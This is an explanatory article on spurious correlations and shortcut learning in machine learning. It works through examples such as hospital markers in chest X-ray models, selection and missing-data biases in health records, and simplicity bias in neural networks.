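# Spurious correlations in machine learning: how models learn them from gaps in data, and how to find them before deployment

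## What a spurious correlation is

A spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in a model's training data but may not hold where people use the model. For example, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays may respond to a metal marker that technicians at one hospital place in the corner of the image. If that hospital treats more pneumonia than the others in the data, the marker predicts the diagnosis fairly well, even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. The marker no longer predicts the diagnosis at hospitals outside the data.

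### Learning from examples

Researchers have studied the problem mostly in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the model should give. A feature is any property of the input that might bear on the answer, such as the colour of a patch of pixels, the outline of an animal, or the presence of a word. The training procedure receives the inputs and labels but no information about which features matter. It adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

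The ordinary way of doing this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function ℓ assigns a penalty to each wrong or hesitant answer, and training searches for the model *f* with the smallest average penalty over the *n* training examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th input and $y_i$ its label. Nothing in the formula refers to the reason why an answer is right.

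Developers then run a held-out test on examples that came from the same source as the training data but were set aside before training. A good result shows that the model has done more than memorise its training examples. It shows much less about performance under distribution shift, which is any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, such as when the new data come from another hospital, a different camera or a later year.

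The standard example is telling cows from camels in photographs. Suppose a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs is half cows and half camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 950 photographs right. Suppose also that the best available rule based on the animal's body gets 940 right, with about the same error rate for all four combinations of animal and ground. If these are the only two candidates and all errors count equally, ERM selects the background rule, and its accuracy on held-out photographs from the same source will also be about 95%. Researchers call the combinations that make up the 950 typical photographs majority groups and those that make up the other 50 minority groups (the words carry no demographic meaning). The background rule is wrong on all 50 minority-group photographs, so its worst-group accuracy,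 meaning its accuracy on the group it handles worst, is zero, compared with about 94% for the body rule. On a desert farm where both animals stand on sand, the background rule would label every cow a camel.

The background in this example is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data through a link that may not hold where the model is used. The animal's body is a core feature because its link to the label holds wherever the model is meant to work. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), makes much the same distinction, and calls features spurious because their correlations with the label tend to change when real-world data shift. Its formal definition is narrower and requires the spurious attribute to occur with more than one label in the training set, as grass occurs with a few camels above.

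Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, objected to an earlier version of that survey's definition because a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. They are right, and this matters most when a training set has a gap, meaning that cases, feature combinations or variables that matter to the task are absent, rare or unrecorded. If the photographer had never seen a camel on grass, the background would be just as spurious and much harder to notice.

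### Why "not causal" is too crude a test

In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if it comes about by chance or through a third factor, without either causing the other. A model can still properly use features that do not cause the label. Medical diagnosis depends on such features, as when a doctor infers an infection from the fever it causes. *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment as an alternative to linear residualization* (2020) points out that the same holds for brain scans. The disease changes the structure of the brain, and the structure produces the pattern of pixels, so a model that infers the disease from the pixels is inferring a cause from its effect. The paper compares these patterns to symptoms, like the tremor of a patient with Parkinson's disease.

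A looser test would accept a causal link in either direction. The symptoms would then no longer count as spurious, but the test would misclassify other cases. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so neither of the two causes the other. Their link is spurious by the textbook definition, yet it is dependable enough in practice that a model that predicted tides from brightness might do reasonably well.

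The looser test also accepts features that it should reject. A prescription is an effect of a disease, but its value as evidence changes when doctors change their prescribing habits. Even a true cause can become an unreliable predictor. Steinmann and colleagues consider a chain in which A causes B and B causes C, where intervening on B breaks the prediction of C from A. For example, if heavy rain raises a river and the river floods a road, a dam that holds back the water would stop rain from predicting the flood.

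What separates the fever from the hospital marker is stability. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) puts the idea formally. Let Y be the label, X a feature or set of features, and E the environment, such as the region or the year from which an example comes. X is stable if

$$P(Y \mid X, E) = P(Y \mid X),$$

that is, if knowledge of the environment adds nothing to the prediction once X is known. Sand fails this condition, since the chance that an animal on sand is a camel differs from one region to the next. Under the assumptions of the paper, stable features can be causes of the label, effects of it, or other causes of those effects. (A recent vaccination belongs to the last kind: it offers a second explanation for a fever, and so changes what the fever indicates.) The unstable features in the same analysis are effects of the label too. Causal direction alone therefore cannot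 do the sorting.

A simpler check for the hospital marker is to test whether it predicts the diagnosis among patients of a single hospital. This follows from an example in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). Features that reveal the hospital can predict the diagnosis across a pooled data set but be useless within any single hospital, where a symptom still predicts it.

Most researchers already judge correlations by something other than causation. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers on the subject by their reasons for calling a correlation undesirable, allowing more than one reason per paper. Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition. The most common objection, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation does not generalise to new data, while 36% called the feature irrelevant to the task, 28% cited social or ethical harm, and 18% objected that a human would not use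 the feature.

Bell and Wang also find a weakness in the most popular answer, generalisation: papers that require it rarely specify to which data. No correlation holds under every possible change, so requiring stability everywhere would make all correlations spurious. The criterion is meaningful only when somebody specifies the place of use, such as particular hospitals and scanners over the next five years. Bell and Wang conclude from this and similar observations that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". That seems too strong. People choose the task and the place of use, but once they have, whether a correlation holds there is a question of fact, even if nobody yet has the data to answer it.

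Answering it takes knowledge of the subject. A radiologist knows that markers vary between hospitals and that fluid in the lungs looks the same in all of them, but training data from a single hospital contain neither fact. The answer also depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues use a well-known set of bird pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, as they do in nature. The water is spurious if the model should recognise the bird, but if it should classify the habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird is the distraction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) therefore leaves it to the analyst, who knows how the model will be used, to decide whether each dependence is spurious.

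People can object to a correlation even when it is stable. Bell and Wang note that online comments that mention minority groups are abusive more often than other comments, because people target these groups with abuse. This correlation is stable, but a filter that relies on it still penalises innocent comments in which people mention that they belong to one of these groups.

### Correlation, encoding and reliance

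It is easy to confuse three claims about a feature: that it correlates with the label, that a model encodes it, and that the model relies on it. Correlation concerns the data alone, and anyone with the right annotations can check it by counting. A model encodes a feature if an observer can recover it from the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. A model relies on a feature if its output changes because of that feature, and this is the claim that matters for safety. A hospital marker can correlate with pneumonia in a data set while a given model ignores it, and the marker can be easy to recover from a model's activations without affecting its diagnoses.

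Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a model can encode information it doesn't need for its task. Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They filtered a large collection of sentence pairs to keep only those whose main verbs were all in the past tense, which left about 70,000 pairs for training. Tense couldn't help a model with these pairs because it never varied. They then froze the trained model and fitted a probe, a small separate classifier, to read the tense of new sentences from the model's internal representation. For one type of model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 82.9% of the time for the same type of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, in which tense did vary. Much of the information came from the pretrained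 word vectors the models started with. When random vectors replaced them in a related comparison, accuracy fell from about 82% to 61%. A probe's success may therefore depend more on a model's starting point than on its task.

A model cannot use a property that its representation does not encode, so *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats extractability as a necessary but not sufficient condition for use.

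Chest X-ray models show a similar separation between the information they encode and the information they use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied 230,697 images from 60,518 patients. For each of 24 patient characteristics, they estimated the part of a model's representation that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, subtracted it, and trained a new classifier for the medical findings on what remained. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, to score how well each characteristic could be read from the representation and how well the classifier identified the findings. Sex was the easiest characteristic to read, at 0.942, but removing it lowered the score for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to read, at 0.774, but removing it lowered that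 score the most, by 0.018.

These numbers don't fully establish reliance. Kim and colleagues describe their measure as associational, and it covers only linear traces. After the subtraction, a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Because the classifier was new each time, it could also compensate with other features correlated with the one removed. The original classifier may therefore have used the characteristic even if the drop was near zero.

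Showing that a model relies on a piece of information calls for an intervention, a principle much older than neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected.

### Clever Hans, shortcuts and other names

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans*, first published in German in 1907, that 90 to 100% of the answers were correct when the questioner knew the solution and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, the horse answered 89% of questions correctly if it could still see the questioner and 6% if it could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without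 noticing when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could control the horse's responses by making the movement on purpose. A "Clever Hans" model gets its right answers from a comparable cue.

The more common term today is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. The paper distinguishes shortcuts from other rules that fit the training data. Some of those rules fail on held-out test data, which is ordinary overfitting. Among the rules that pass, shortcuts fail on data from a different distribution, while the intended solution still works.

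In a toy experiment from the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this set, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The held-out pictures followed the same pattern, so testing on them could not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned this shortcut. A learner's inductive bias is whatever in its architecture, loss and training procedure makes it favor one rule over others that fit the data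 equally well.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call the field "terminologically fractured" and say that researchers mostly cite work from their own community. The terms are also confusing because they refer to different kinds of things. In Steinmann and colleagues' usage, a spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on one. "Simplicity bias" is a tendency of training to favour simple patterns. "Group robustness" (steady accuracy across subgroups) and "domain generalisation" (accuracy on unseen kinds of data) are goals. Distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation are families of training methods. The first minimises the worst-case loss instead of the average, and the second looks for features that stay predictive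 across environments. Many machine-learning papers also call the spurious feature itself a "confounder". Steinmann and colleagues advise keeping that word for its meaning in causal analysis, which is the common cause of two correlated things, as the moon is of tides and bright nights.

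## How gaps in data create misleading features

Four kinds of gap can turn an irrelevant property of the input into a good predictor of the label, and one data set can have all four. Some combinations of features and labels may be rare or absent. The data may omit a common cause of the property and the label. The people who collected the data may have chosen cases for reasons related to the label. Finally, values may be missing, and whether a value is missing may itself predict the label.

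### Combinations that are rare or absent

Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 chest X-rays for a pneumonia detector, and each puts its own marker in the corner of its images. Hospital A treats more of the serious cases.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Marker B | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A model that uses only the marker, predicting "ill" for A and "healthy" for B, is right about 400 images from each hospital, or 80% of the 1,000. If the link disappeared and each hospital had 250 ill and 250 healthy patients, the same model would be right about only 250 images from each, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

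The phi coefficient φ measures the strength of the link in such a table. It is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the link is perfect. For this table it is

$$\varphi = \frac{400 \cdot 400 - 100 \cdot 100}{\sqrt{500 \cdot 500 \cdot 500 \cdot 500}} = 0.6.$$

The 200 X-rays that break the pattern are the only ones that count against the marker rule during training.

If those two cells are empty, hospital A sends 500 ill patients and hospital B sends 500 healthy ones. The marker rule is then right every time, and no learner can separate the marker from the disease from this data alone. Suppose a second team wants a program to recognise which hospital took an X-ray, and labels images from hospital A with 1 and those from hospital B with 0. The pneumonia team labels ill patients with 1 and healthy ones with 0, so the two teams have identical training sets. Any training procedure will therefore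 give them the same model (or, if it involves chance, the same range of models). But for a healthy patient at hospital A, the pneumonia team needs the answer 0 and the second team needs 1, and no model can give both.

Neither a better algorithm nor another million images from the same two cells would break this tie. A learner's inductive bias might favour the lungs, but that preference would come from its design, not the data. Images from a few dozen healthy patients at hospital A would be more informative than the extra million.

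### Chest X-rays from several hospitals

The hospital marker is a real example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, 2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of the difference arose because the Mount Sinai labels counted a report as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

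A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Within each source, its AUROC was lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined score can exceed both because AUROC is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. In the combined collection, about 73% of such pairs match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a model can rank those pairs correctly just by identifying the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

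A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal marker strongly influenced its predictions, but cropping the marker out would probably have changed little because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. The network divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

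Zech and colleagues then varied the gap on purpose. They built five data sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source, and changed how they split the pneumonia cases between the sources while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on held-out images from both | AUROC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
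| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the split became more uneven, the network scored higher on its own sources and lower in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, and the margins of error for the balanced and most uneven splits overlap. But the difference between the two columns is statistically significant for all four uneven splits.

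In 2020, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on data with no negative X-rays from one source and no positive ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) pointed out this problem in several detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They rebuilt such a data set, taking the positive images from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images from the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays. Their models did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

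DeGrave and colleagues checked what the models relied on by swapping the text markers between a positive and a negative image. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had far smaller effects. This test used one pair of images. But moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

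Choosing sources more carefully didn't solve the problem. When DeGrave and colleagues took both positive and negative images from the region of Valencia, the models again did much worse on outside data. The negative images still came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times. Training a model to ignore where an image came from, a popular remedy, cannot work when one source supplies all the positive images and another supplies all the negative ones, because the model would have to ignore the diagnosis as well.

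Later work supports the diagnosis and suggests that better data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes tests for two shortcuts, image sharpness and contrast. Both were present in COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, and absent from three collections curated by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges* reports a similar problem with sound, where classifiers that detect COVID-19 from coughs or speech perform worse once researchers control for biases in the recordings. A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason.

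### How strong the link has to be

A much weaker link than perfect separation can be enough to mislead a model. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. They studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique in which laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound. They used calf images from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The images came from two devices of the same commercial model.

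Each device left its own traces, such as streaks from broken sensors. A five-step correction removed much of the visible difference between devices, but a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. It reached 0.98 even on patches 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, when it could use all the recorded wavelengths. The disease was much harder to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

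Bender and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on data sets with different values of φ between device and disease. At φ = 0, the classifiers treated patients from both devices about equally. At φ = 0.25, they were already biased towards classifying patients from one device as ill. In the two-hospital table, a φ of 0.25 corresponds to about 313 ill patients at hospital A and 188 at hospital B, a difference that could easily arise when hospitals serve different populations. At φ = 1, the classifiers gave every patient from the same device the same diagnosis.

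The threshold of 0.25 may not apply in other settings. Bender and colleagues suggest that the same correlation would be less harmful if the device trace were weaker or the disease were easier to detect. The two devices were also different versions of the same model, so some of the difference between them may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

### Common causes missing from the data

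Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and these patients are also more likely to have pneumonia. The severity of a patient's condition therefore affects both the kind of scan and the diagnosis. If the data omit severity, they show only that portable scans and pneumonia are correlated.

Suppose half the patients at a hospital are severely ill. Of these, 60% have pneumonia and 90% get a portable scan. In the other half, 10% have pneumonia and 10% get a portable scan. Within each half, the type of scan is unrelated to pneumonia. In the combined data, however, 55% of patients with portable scans have pneumonia, compared with 15% of the rest. If the hospital later uses portable scanners for everyone, the share of patients with portable scans who have pneumonia drops to 35%. A model that relies on the type of scan will then predict pneumonia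 too often.

This kind of gap can occur within a single hospital. Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 41.1% of portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. A network correctly identified the department for all 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the differences only when they looked through the images afterwards.

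Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, examined how much of a model's performance such variables could explain. They used 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed a fracture. A model that used only the images predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. The same image features identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. Details of the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image.

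To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues left the images alone and changed the mix of patients in the test. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that did not, chosen to be as similar as possible in a growing list of respects:

| How they chose the patients without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
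| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. When researchers match at all, they most often match only by age and sex, which would not have revealed the problem here.

The model was deliberately weak because Badgeley and colleagues needed to train many models quickly. They shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, reduced each to ten numbers, and had only 572 training images with fractures. They ran the same test on a stronger model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. That model first cropped the image to the hip joint and then processed it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It was also trained on more images, a larger share of which showed fractures, and all of its patients came from emergency departments. The result shows that a model can detect the fracture itself, but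 the two models differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. The test of the stronger model was also less strict because there were fewer variables to match on.

Training can account for a variable that someone has recorded. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to be invariant to the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, which often differs between portable and standard scans. The model did better at outside hospitals than one with ordinary training. The method needs a record of the direction for each image, so it would not have helped with a difference that nobody had noticed.

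A missing variable can be a step between the feature and the outcome rather than a common cause of both. In one well-known data set, asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients from dying because the data did not record that doctors had treated patients with asthma more intensively.

### Selective collection of cases

Selection can create a correlation between two things that are unrelated in the wider population. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have pneumonia, 100 have a broken leg, and 10 have both, as one would expect if the two were unrelated. The hospital sees only the 190 people who have at least one of these conditions. Of the 100 patients with a broken leg, 10 have pneumonia. The other 90 patients all have pneumonia. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn that a broken leg is strong evidence against pneumonia.

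Researchers can introduce selection themselves when they exclude patients with too little data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Doctors grade such patients on a standard scale of physical health, where class 1 is the healthiest. Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as patients in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Any rule that requires a minimum number of results will exclude mainly healthy people, leaving few examples of healthy patients in a model's training data.

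Uneven sampling can also create patterns that look biological. In records of critically ill patients, glucose levels varied over the day, and researchers first attributed this to the body's internal clock. As *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* recounts, later work showed that at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

### Missing values that carry information

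Doctors order laboratory tests when they are worried, so a missing result can indicate that the patient seemed well. Agniel, Kohane and Weber measured this effect in *Biases in electronic health record data* (2018), using records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's chance of survival. They also compared the timing of orders with the test results for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of them (68%).

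A missing test can carry real information about a patient, and Agniel and colleagues note that researchers can use it if they model it explicitly. If a hospital's testing habits stay the same, a missing test there may remain a good sign. But if another hospital runs a standard set of tests on every patient, or skips a test because the laboratory is closed at weekends, a missing test no longer means the same thing. Intensive-care records have the same weakness.

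Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily hide which ones were missing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to estimate missing values for 39 blood measurements before predicting complications. According to the paper, the prediction model still had partial access to information about which values had been missing. Estimated values can differ from measured ones in recognisable ways, for instance by varying less.

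### Why more data may not help

When a data set has a gap, the natural response is to collect more data. If the new data come from the same process, however, they will have the same gap. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked this out mathematically for language. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as one word, gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means that

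$$P(y = 1 \mid x_i = 1) = 0.5$$

for every word $x_i$. The word "amazing" would appear equally often in positive and negative film reviews, and a model would have to read the rest of the sentence.

They then model human bias as selective collection. A person draws examples from this ideal population but, whenever "amazing" appears in a negative review, discards the example with probability *r* and draws another. For every 100 positive reviews with the word, 100(1 − *r*) negative ones survive, so the share of positive reviews among those with the word becomes

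$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If the person discards half of these negative reviews, the share is two thirds. The formula does not include the size of the data set, so a larger sample only brings the observed share closer to this biased value.

More data makes small biases easier to detect. Under a test as strict as the one Gardner and colleagues used, a word that appears 100 times stands out only if about 75% of its uses have the same label. For a word that appears 10,000 times, about 52.5% is enough. A bias of *r* = 0.1 produces a share of 52.6%, so it would be undetectable at 100 uses and just detectable at 10,000. Gardner and colleagues saw this effect in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. In the full dataset, many words were linked to a label, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". In a random 24%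 of the data, far fewer words stood out, although people had written the sentences in the same way.

Models learned these links. Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, and compared the 50 words most strongly linked to each label with the 50 least linked. The most strongly linked words raised the predicted probability of their label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the least linked words did. For RTE, a similar data set about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. This fits the idea that models learn small biases more firmly from larger data sets, but the two tests used different models, and single words are unusual inputs for both.

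Gardner and colleagues conclude that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious in a language-understanding task. This standard is sensible for testing whether a model understands language, but too strict for most practical uses. They accept that a system built only to sort film reviews can benefit from knowing that "amazing" is usually praise. If reviewers keep using the word that way, the correlation will still hold after the system is deployed.

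Changing the collection process is more promising. Gardner and colleagues expect adding annotators to help if their biases are unrelated and cancel out, but not if they all pick up the same habits from the same instructions. Another option is to edit existing examples and relabel them. In Gardner and colleagues' model, this removes the bias if the edits change the label about half the time, regardless of which words change. Edits to a set of yes-or-no questions changed the label at a median rate of 43%, and most of the links between words and labels disappeared. Edits to a set of film reviews changed the label every time, and the links remained about as strong as before. The mathematical result assumes that words and edits are independent, which is never quite true of real text, so Gardner and colleagues treat it as a guideline.

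Adding data from a new source can fill some gaps but create another. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four large public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels. They trained models on one collection, added a second, and tested on both. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy, even though the test included images from it. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whom a rule based only on the hospital would classify correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the models had begun to rely on the hospital. The damage was usually greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original.

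One fix is to drop images until the disease is equally common in both collections. This improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second collection had hurt, but it beat a single collection in only 33 of them. Because balancing discards data, it can also make results worse, as it did in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second collection had helped.

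## Why training prefers the simpler feature

When a hospital marker and the appearance of the lungs predict the diagnosis equally well in the training data, a network's inductive bias determines which one it uses. Neural networks often have a simplicity bias, a tendency to fit the data with simple rules.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Suppose each input consists of seven yes-or-no answers, and its label is also "yes" or "no". There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a learner is given the correct labels for 64 of them. The other 64 could have any labels, so 2⁶⁴ different rules (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly. For any unseen input, half of these rules give "yes" and half give "no". A learner with no bias, which picks one of the rules at random, therefore does no better on average than a coin toss on unseen inputs. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's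 razor?* (Mingard, Rees et al., 2023) uses this setting to compare such a learner with neural networks.

The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible target rules, every learner does equally badly. A learner can therefore do well only if its bias suits the problems it is given. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that neural networks succeed because real problems share a lot of structure and the networks' preference for simple rules fits it.

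The preference for simpler rules exists before training starts. Mingard and colleagues set a network's parameters at random 100 million times and recorded which rule each setting produced. They counted a rule as more complex the less its list of 128 answers could be compressed, so "always yes" was very simple and a random list was very complex. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

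### A simple and a complex feature side by side

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a simple and a complex feature predict the label equally well. Each feature in the synthetic data was a single number. For the simple feature, one class lay between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separated them. For each complex feature, the two classes alternated in five bands along the number line, so separating them took four cuts. A typical data set had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict every label.

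They also made an image version by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class always showed a zero above a car, and the other a one above a truck. As in the two-hospital example with empty cells, no training image broke the pattern.

Shah and colleagues measured how much a network relies on a feature by replacing that feature in test examples with the same feature from a randomly chosen example, leaving the label and everything else unchanged. The network's performance drops to chance if it relies only on that feature, and its outputs stay the same if it ignores the feature.

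The networks relied only on the simple feature. On the synthetic data, randomising it reduced them to chance, while randomising all the complex features at once left their performance perfect and their confidence unchanged. This was still true when there were 249 complex features and one simple one. On the images, four standard architectures likewise relied only on the digit. The networks could learn the harder features. Without the simple feature, they reached 100% on the synthetic data, and one architecture reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

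Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less predictive than the others. In 10% of the examples, its value fell near zero and gave no information about the label. A rule based on it could guess half of those correctly, for an overall accuracy of 95%. The complex features, now with seven bands each, still predicted every label. Networks of six different sizes reached only 94 to 95% accuracy on test data, and randomising the simple feature again reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet they got at least 98% of the *training* examples right, presumably by memorising many of those where the simple feature was uninformative.

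Searching over training settings did not fix the preference for the simpler feature. Neither did combining several networks or using adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail.

Shah and colleagues also proved that, for a small network and a simplified version of the data, training makes the network rely almost exclusively on the simple feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) extended the proof to a broader class of data, though only for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They also found that networks trained on real photographs depended on a small part of the input's dimensions, although the rest held enough information to classify the images well. Here simplicity means using few dimensions rather than needing few cuts, and a rule can be simple in one sense but not the other.

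The extreme result comes from ordinary training on rather artificial data, so other training methods may avoid it. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes a modified method that got networks to extract more information from the photograph in the digit-and-photograph images. But in language modelling, several related methods did not significantly improve on ordinary ensembles.

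### Predictive features and available features

Counting cuts works for synthetic data, but nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise pneumonia. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two broader measures. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Hermann and colleagues used synthetic data in which a core feature alone gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature did so less often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier used the shortcut to some extent, so the researchers counted only reliance beyond that level as bias.

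When both features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more even though it was less predictive. This bias towards the more available feature was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, had almost none of it, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it.

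The paper also derives the trade-off mathematically for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Let *a* be a feature's amplification and *μ* the distance between the average of each class and the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. The network is more sensitive to the shortcut when

$$a_{\text{shortcut}}\,\mu_{\text{shortcut}} > a_{\text{core}}\,\mu_{\text{core}}.$$

A core feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. The model therefore relies more on the shortcut once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the core feature. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

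In images, a feature's availability depends partly on how much area it covers. Hermann and colleagues trained a standard image network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less predictive than the smaller shape's. They found a similar effect with the bird pictures, where the background usually covers more of the image than the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much further than it would for an ideal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on those birds.

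Availability may also be why a weak correlation was enough to bias the photoacoustic classifiers of Bender and colleagues.

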